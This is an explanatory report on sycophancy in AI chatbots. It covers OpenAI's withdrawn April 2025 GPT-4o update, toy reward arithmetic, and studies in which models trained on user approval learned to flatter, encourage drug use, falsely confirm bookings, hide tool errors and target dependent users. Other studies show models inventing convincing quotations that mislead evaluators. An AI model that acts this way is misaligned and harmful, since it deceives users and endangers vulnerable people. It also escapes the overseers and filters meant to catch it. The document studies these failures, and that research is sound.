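According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and reached all users on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday, they tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

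The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted an example from Reddit in which a user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000 in it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the updated model fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

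Part of the problem may have come from the system prompt rather than the training. Willison points out that the prompt had told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe". He suspects that OpenAI removed this line on Sunday night, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

### How a small extra reward can favour flattery

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning, using several rewards that measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior. OpenAI believes that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the other changes, weakened its "primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy. It didn't explain what the primary reward measures.

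A small example shows how this could happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. One answer explains why few people would go there, and the other praises the idea. Let $R$ be the primary reward, $T$ the thumbs reward and $w$ the share of the weight on thumbs, so that the total reward is

$$(1-w)R+wT.$$

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
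|---|---|---|
| Primary reward $R$ | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Thumbs reward $T$ | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Total with no weight on thumbs | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Total with 10% on thumbs | 0.675 | 0.670 |
| Total with 20% on thumbs | 0.650 | 0.690 |

With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the primary reward still has four times as much weight, but the flattering answer now scores higher and training makes it more likely. Thumbs have such a large effect because they differ by 0.40 between the two answers, while the primary rewards differ by only 0.05. Writing $c$ for the candid answer and $f$ for the flattering one, the flattering answer wins when

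$$\frac{w}{1-w}>\frac{R_c-R_f}{T_f-T_c}=\frac{0.05}{0.40}=0.125,$$

which means any weight above about 11%. A developer who looks only at the weights could easily miss this.

The example also shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, which OpenAI thinks is what happened. Suppose that better memory of the user makes the flattering answer more personal and raises its primary reward from 0.65 to 0.67. If thumbs ratings carry no weight, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.67. It also scores higher if thumbs ratings carry 10% of the weight and memory is unchanged. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.688 to 0.675.

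### How much the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". Researchers usually test such an explanation with an ablation, retraining the model with one change left out at a time and comparing the results. OpenAI didn't publish one. The closest public equivalent is the experiment by Han and colleagues at Meta, who varied only the weight on users' heart reactions and got a warmer, less helpful chatbot.

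Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams examined how they had made the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Their reporting also shows that the thumbs reward can't be the whole explanation, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI describes the thumbs reward as new in the April update, so it couldn't have caused the flattery in March. It more likely strengthened a tendency the model already had.

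It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also said that it teaches its models with signals such as these ratings, as though this were routine. OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for years, so Willison was surprised to learn from the later post-mortem that it had apparently not used them as a reward before.

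### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions, and they ran an A/B test on the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

Experienced staff at OpenAI also chat with each candidate to judge how it behaves, which the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team found HH "off", too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. OpenAI says that some testers felt something was slightly wrong but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

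In either version of events, OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite its own experts' unease. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy that could have backed up the experts. Results from its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm caused by malicious users, not sycophancy toward users who ask for praise. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

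User approval therefore failed both as a reward and as a release test. The failures were connected, because a model trained to get approval should score well on a test of approval, whether it gets that approval by being useful or by flattering people. OpenAI needed a measure that penalized flattery, and the vibe check was the only one it had.

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. In later research, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people, too few to noticeably change the average even if they all disliked the new version. Some may have liked it because it agreed with them.

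Public feedback did expose the problem after the release. Users complained and posted absurd examples, and OpenAI acted by Sunday. These users were often testing ChatGPT on purpose and could share what they found, whereas someone in an A/B test usually judges one answer to a question they care about. But public ridicule works best against blatant flattery, and it didn't stop OpenAI from going back to the March version, which was also sycophantic, but less obviously.

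### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The best controlled evidence on sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). To measure how common the behaviour is, they first gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI.

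The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to take one side or the other.

| Effect of agreement, compared with criticism | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
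|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +43% and +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −21% and −28% | −10% |

Participants also rated the agreeable answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they were 13% more inclined to use the agreeable chatbot again. A company that judged the two chatbots by ratings and expected return visits would have chosen the agreeable one, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

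As in ordinary use of ChatGPT, each participant in the experiments saw only one kind of answer. But the experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral answers as agreement, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but did not track whether they did.

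Cheng and colleagues found that making the replies warmer or more mechanical didn't significantly change their harmful effect on people's judgement of the conflict. Removing the gushing language from GPT-4o would have made it less irritating, but it could still have told people they were right when they weren't.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using Claude to detect signs that a chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. When users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, they rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this more favourably than average. Claude risked distorting beliefs most often through sycophantic validation, such as confirming that a user was the target of a conspiracy, and much less often through outright invention.

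This is a correlation, and people who come looking for agreement may be more likely to press thumbs-up. Severe cases were also rare, at 0.076% of conversations for distorted beliefs. But most users who seemed to have acted on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down.

The risk also varied by subject, with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showing at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. Someone wrongly told that their partner is a narcissist may never get a correction as clear as the one a programmer gets when code doesn't run.

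### Should thumbs be a reward at all?

OpenAI defended thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That supports using thumbs to find mistakes more than using them as a reward. Staff can check the answers that many users dislike and correct the wrong ones, whereas a reward makes disliked answers less likely without anyone checking them, even when they were candid answers that users didn't want to hear.

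Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, praised the company for publishing its account but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. He doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that rewards shouldn't come from users. He reasoned that a model rewarded by users learns to exploit people's minds, whereas one that finds a way to cheat on mathematics problems produces technically correct answers that don't hold up.

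Shear is right that these errors harm different people, but his rule would also exclude useful signals. Cursor trained on which code suggestions its users accepted or rejected, and this reduced unwanted interruptions. Avoiding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also wouldn't guarantee a candid chatbot, since paid annotators can enjoy agreement too. Researchers interviewed by Fortune (2025) considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem that small fixes wouldn't solve, because it arises from how companies develop and train their models.

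Lowe's more cautious position fits the evidence better. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry some information about quality, but their errors favour flattery, and reinforcement learning exploits such errors. A company that uses these ratings as a reward needs another measure that reliably detects flattery, which OpenAI didn't have in April 2025.

### The version that came back and the lawsuits

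The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, but its sycophantic predecessor stayed in use for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Cases collected by journalists can't show how common such crises are or what caused each one, and many can't be due to the thumbs reward. For example, Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the update existed.

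A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also casts doubt on the usage figures that had favoured HH. The researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely or distressed may have used the chatbot more, so it didn't necessarily cause the difference.

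Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. The attorneys general of eight states sued on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting its products as safe. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

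OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young people and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts have yet to decide these claims. The events of April 2025 support part of the states' argument, since OpenAI released HH over its own experts' objections after users returned to it more often. But the company withdrew it within days, which suggests that flattery was not the goal.

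### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let volunteers try some versions early. Volunteers may catch blatant flattery, as the users who complained in April did, but they are no more representative of all users than the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

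For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the training as well. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the café example, subtracting 0.05 from the flattering answer's total would put the candid answer back ahead, even with 20% of the weight on thumbs ratings.

On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to look for sycophancy as well as to measure approval. However, if the same kind of automatic grader supplied both the reward and the measurements, GPT-5 may have partly learned to avoid just the flattery that the grader detects.

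In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts and added new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. By September 2026 it was also paying contractors to rate real chats for sycophancy, among other things.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It didn't say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were still used as a reward, how much weight they had, or how it measured long-term usefulness.

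OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo's goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target can affect models only indirectly, by giving managers a reason to prefer the candidate that, like HH, brings people back most often.

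## Simulated users who reward harmful answers

OpenAI combined its reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with several others when it trained the GPT-4o update. In November 2024, five months before that release, Williams and colleagues published an experiment in which user approval was the only reward. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. It learned to encourage drug use, to confirm bookings it hadn't made, and to give harmful advice mainly to the users who would reward it. This early result from small models and simulated users shows what such training can produce, but not how often this happens in real products.

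### How the simulation worked

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the model never saw the same one twice in training. They covered four settings:

- **Therapy:** the user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger, and often wants permission to give in to it.
- **Booking:** the user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
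- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication, then decides and tells the chatbot how it went.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question whose wording hints at their own views.

Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, or ten of each from 160 conversations. They had wanted the model to give occasional thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings itself, but models were bad at this. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the method for single yes-or-no labels, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

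### What the model learned

In the main runs, every user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could earn their approval.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage the harmful behaviour | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Hide the error, often by confirming a booking that didn't exist | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | Leave out the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
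| Politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

These ratings measure approval, so Williams and colleagues checked for harm separately. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge most of the conversations, and in the advice setting they counted how often users went ahead with the risky action. Before training, the model behaved safely almost everywhere, with exceptions in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

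In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained model called it "a great idea". In the advice setting, a transplant patient wanted to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the model suggested "a little break".

Some of this behaviour carried over to settings the model hadn't trained on. After training only on risky advice, the model also falsely confirmed bookings, and its average booking rating rose from 2.91 to 7.68. But training on bookings barely changed the ratings in the advice and political settings and slightly lowered them in the therapy setting.

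### Approval that comes before the harm

Even a user who isn't gullible can reward a false booking. Someone told they have a table for Friday has good reason to be pleased, and discovers the problem only at the restaurant. The transplant patient feels better for a day without side effects, while any damage to the organ comes later. Both users give sincere ratings before any harm appears, and training uses only those early ratings.

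A company could penalise false confirmations by asking for another rating after the date of the booking, but delayed feedback helps only if the user finds out what happened. The model also learned to talk users out of booking after the tool had failed. Someone who decides against a film festival may never learn that the chatbot couldn't have bought the ticket, so waiting wouldn't change their rating.

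Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns instead of one or two. Harm didn't increase significantly, but the training was unstable, so this result is weak evidence of what a better method would produce. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long-term outcomes improve.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Many people who ask a therapist about overspending would rather hear an uncomfortable truth than get permission to spend. The researchers therefore split the users in the therapy setting into two groups. They told the rating model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of the harmful behaviour and that the other users wanted to be discouraged from it.

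The chatbot's input didn't include these instructions, but it did include a profile of each user, like the memories some chatbots keep. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers while behaving well with everyone else.

In one example, the researchers gave the trained model two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. When the profile described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model offered to help him do so. When it described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model told him to assert his dominance and said his wife should be more submissive.

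The average ratings show why training favours this split.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

Let $p$ be the chance that a particular user is gameable. If the first two rows are typical of safe and harmful answers, a harmful answer has the higher expected rating when

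$$8.61p+1.42(1-p)>4.30p+6.79(1-p),$$

which is true when $p$ is above about 55%. If the model couldn't tell users apart, $p$ would be 2% for everyone and safe answers would easily win. But a profile that describes someone as completely dependent on the chatbot raises $p$ to nearly 100% for that person. The highest average rating then comes from harmful answers for the gameable users and safe answers for the rest.

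### Why the average looks healthy

A company that tracked only the average rating would see an improvement. With 2% gameable users, the average before training is

$$0.02\times4.30+0.98\times6.79\approx6.74,$$

and afterwards it is

$$0.02\times6.50+0.98\times7.14\approx7.13.$$

Most of this 0.39-point rise comes from ordinary users, who also liked the new answers better. Looking at the two groups separately wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the gameable users' ratings rose more. Someone other than the user has to judge the answers to find the harm.

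That person also has to read enough conversations to find a harmful one. Even if every gameable user (2% of users) received a harmful answer, a random sample of 50 therapy conversations would have a 36% chance of containing none, since $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$. If therapy-like conversations made up 5% of a chatbot's traffic, only about one in 1,000 of all its conversations would be harmful.

### Adding safety data and filtering the votes

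Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix in public datasets of better and worse answers that other developers use for safety training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, probably because the two kinds of data don't conflict much. A model can learn to refuse the dangerous requests in a safety dataset and still encourage users whose profiles resemble those of the gameable group.

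The other was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tested four versions of this filter. One used a yes-or-no judgement, another gave GPT-4o-mini a long list of principles, and a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth kept harmful answers as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the stricter scale and negative examples didn't add up when the two were combined.

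In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all. One user had wondered whether reading subtitles at a film festival would be tiring. After the ticket tool failed, the model trained with filtering agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. It was surprising that filtering didn't catch this, because GPT-4o-mini could see the error and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. But each sentence of the answer was reasonable, which made the deception harder to detect.

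The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings, where it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained. For example, a lorry driver suggested that smoking might be necessary for his job, and the model trained on the filtered conversations agreed. Users probably still gave the highest ratings to the most indulgent answers that passed the filter. Training on those answers would make the model more indulgent, until it gave answers that the filter would have removed.

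### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers ran the trained models on three public tests, on all of which lower scores are better. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much the model's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when the user says they like it or wrote it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence with toxic language.

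| Therapy model | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gameable users, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A careful developer might have noticed the higher scores when all users were gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no worse than before training. Adding safety data produced the best scores in the table, so a developer relying on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked, even though the model was still harmful in therapy conversations.

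The tests missed the problem because none of them gives the model a profile of a dependent user who wants permission to do something harmful. In another check, Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with a minority of gameable users whether a user should try methamphetamine. The model strongly advised against it when given no profile, but recommended the drug when they added two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, although no attacker planted this one.

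They suggest instead examining answers to the kinds of conversation used in training. Outside testers usually can't do this, because only the developer has those conversations. A language model can help read the answers, but GPT-4o-mini was much better at recognising open encouragement of drug use than subtle discouragement from booking.

Reading the model's written reasoning might also help, though not reliably. When the researchers asked the model to explain its goals before answering, it sometimes wrote openly about exploiting a user's dependence, but more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations, so the explanations may not reflect what produced the answers.

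### How much depends on the invented users

One objection is that the researchers built the result into the simulation. They told the rating model which users wanted approval for harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and they told the rating model that users dislike errors and told the chatbot that users couldn't see its instructions. In the advice setting, users who took the risk always had a good experience. But the chatbot still broke its instructions not to give ticket details after an error.

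Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this setup are unrealistic. They argue that the simulated users don't have to be typical, because the experiment with 2% of such users shows that a small minority is enough. They also argue that some weaknesses affect everyone, since nobody can penalise an error they can't see.

The reply is convincing about the size of the minority, but the model also has to identify gameable users. By the calculation above, a harmful answer has the higher expected reward only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds about 55%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue would have to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to 55%. The profiles in the experiment provided such a clue, but real users' profiles may not.

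The researchers also tested other clues to which users were gameable. When the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model learned to target gameable users faster than when the profiles described gullibility. When there were no profiles and both groups started with identical messages, the model could tell the groups apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

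However, half of the users in these tests were gameable, so a clue only has to be about 1.25 times as common among gameable users for a harmful answer to increase the model's expected reward. The tests therefore show that a model can use arbitrary or weak clues, but not that it could identify gameable users from their tone alone if they made up only 2% of users. A chatbot that remembers months of personal conversations would have more clues to use.

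Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on most annotators, and the researchers cite a separate experiment in which real evaluators approved wrong answers.

They didn't test their result on real people, partly because repeatedly releasing such models would be costly and possibly unethical. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This suggests that such training may contribute to the harm, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, whatever the training method.

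### Larger models and later evidence

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma 2 models from Google as in Llama. The largest Gemma model had 27 billion parameters. All these models are far weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026. A stronger model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, but it might also have safety training that is harder to undo, and these experiments can't show which would matter more.

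*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models become more sycophantic when a prompt contains emotional context. If models already respond differently to emotional users, training on those users' approval could amplify the difference, though the paper didn't test such training.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what users write about flattering chatbots. Some had stopped chatting with them and used them only for practical tasks. One wrote that people begin to accept the flattery "out of loneliness". These posts fit the assumption that users react differently to the same behaviour, but they don't show how people rate individual answers or how many would reward harmful ones.

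*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how the process might develop over a longer period. Agreeable answers bring a user back, the user reveals more, and the system can then exploit what it has learned. The paper calls this "a possible mechanism to test" and says that the studies it cites don't establish the full sequence.

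## Experiments with evaluators who know less than the model

The simulated users in that experiment rewarded whatever their instructions told them to like. Real people can also reward a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong, and several experiments have measured how often this happens.

### More approval without more right answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the right answers.

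In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, too long to read carefully in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

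The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the problem's two easiest tests. In a pilot, the students had checked programs similarly, with two or three simple tests.

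The table shows how judgements of 250 questions per task changed with training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

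The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. In the first version of the reading task, people ended up doing worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase.

Carelessness doesn't explain the higher error rate either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% of the evaluators in one reading version, 76% in the other, and nine of the ten students. With so few students, the programming result is only just statistically significant.

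The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's, so an evaluator who relied on a few simple tests would favour the worse program.

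Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose and the models misled people much less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

The result depends heavily on training details that the paper didn't mention. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the published code and found that the training had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what was left. The reward models never received the story. Training therefore rewarded the model for sounding as though it had found the right answer when it usually couldn't have. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or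 B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the version with general preferences, using the newer Llama 3.1. This time, both models had the full story, and the policy could reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again, the new model's accuracy barely rose above chance, so having the full text evidently made a large difference.

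This re-examination also has gaps, since it covers only one of the three versions and no people judged the new answers. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong 28% of the time, and people may find those mistakes more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the programming experiment, in which the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

The original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since people often lack the time to check a long text. This is true of a user who asks a chatbot about a contract they haven't read, but the chatbot normally has the contract. The human judgements remain good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing. The size of the effect is little guide to ordinary training, in which the model can often earn its reward by being right. Carroll, who also worked on the experiments with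 simulated users, doesn't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The disagreement is about how often ordinary training with paid annotators produces models that mislead.

### How many of a model's mistakes people catch

By 2026, untrained people were less accurate than even a small model on most kinds of question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online the same questions. Three to five people answered each question, and the table shows the accuracy of their majority answer on some of the tests.

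| Test | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Detecting deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Detecting deception (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| All eight tests in the main comparison | 49.9% | 68.9% |

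The model got 31.1% of the questions wrong. People correctly answered roughly 29% of those, or 8.9% of all the questions. This is only a rough guide to how many of the model's mistakes they would catch as users, because they answered the questions themselves, whereas a user sees the model's answer first and may either spot a flaw in it or find it persuasive. GPT-5-mini is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, whose remaining mistakes are probably harder to find.

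If someone could always tell whether to trust the people or the model, the combined accuracy would be 77.8%. The best practical rule reached 69.3%, 0.4 points better than the model alone. It relied on how confident the people and the model were, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A developer deciding which user complaints to believe faces a similar problem.

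Experts miss many mistakes too. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a planted error (21% of the time) as after seeing a correct assessment (17%), so their revisions were little evidence of whether the AI had been right.

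### Giving evaluators a critic

If people can't find the mistakes in an answer alone, another model might point them out. In an early OpenAI test of this idea, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), annotators who saw a model's criticisms of an answer found more flaws in about the same time and gave lower ratings.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then compared several reviews of the altered program, which was easier because they knew what a good review should mention. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these comparisons using much the same method as for InstructGPT.

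CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers came from the group that helped train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes over each review. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time even on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally.

Human reviewers wrote more complete reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments, but they also raised more false alarms. People working alone reported the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, CriticGPT alone reported far more, and people with its help fell in between. People with help caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and their main contribution was to delete some of its false alarms.

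Detection and false alarms tend to rise together because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug. OpenAI could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate reviews and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer reviews, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have meant collecting new data and training a separate model. They also didn't test whether better reviews led to a better chatbot.

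OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who read its review agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who saw no review lowered the rating that far in 6% of cases. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Still, a fair number of the "flawless" answers had faults that the first contractor had missed.

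### When the helper is wrong

More recent studies separate the cases where the AI helper is right from those where it is wrong. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was correct and 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. The suggestions mostly led people to adopt right answers and did little to help them reject wrong ones.

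AI assistance can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences with several kinds of AI assistance. When they saw the model's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the model had misjudged. Showing them only search results avoided this but didn't help them on the other sentences, perhaps because they ignored the results.

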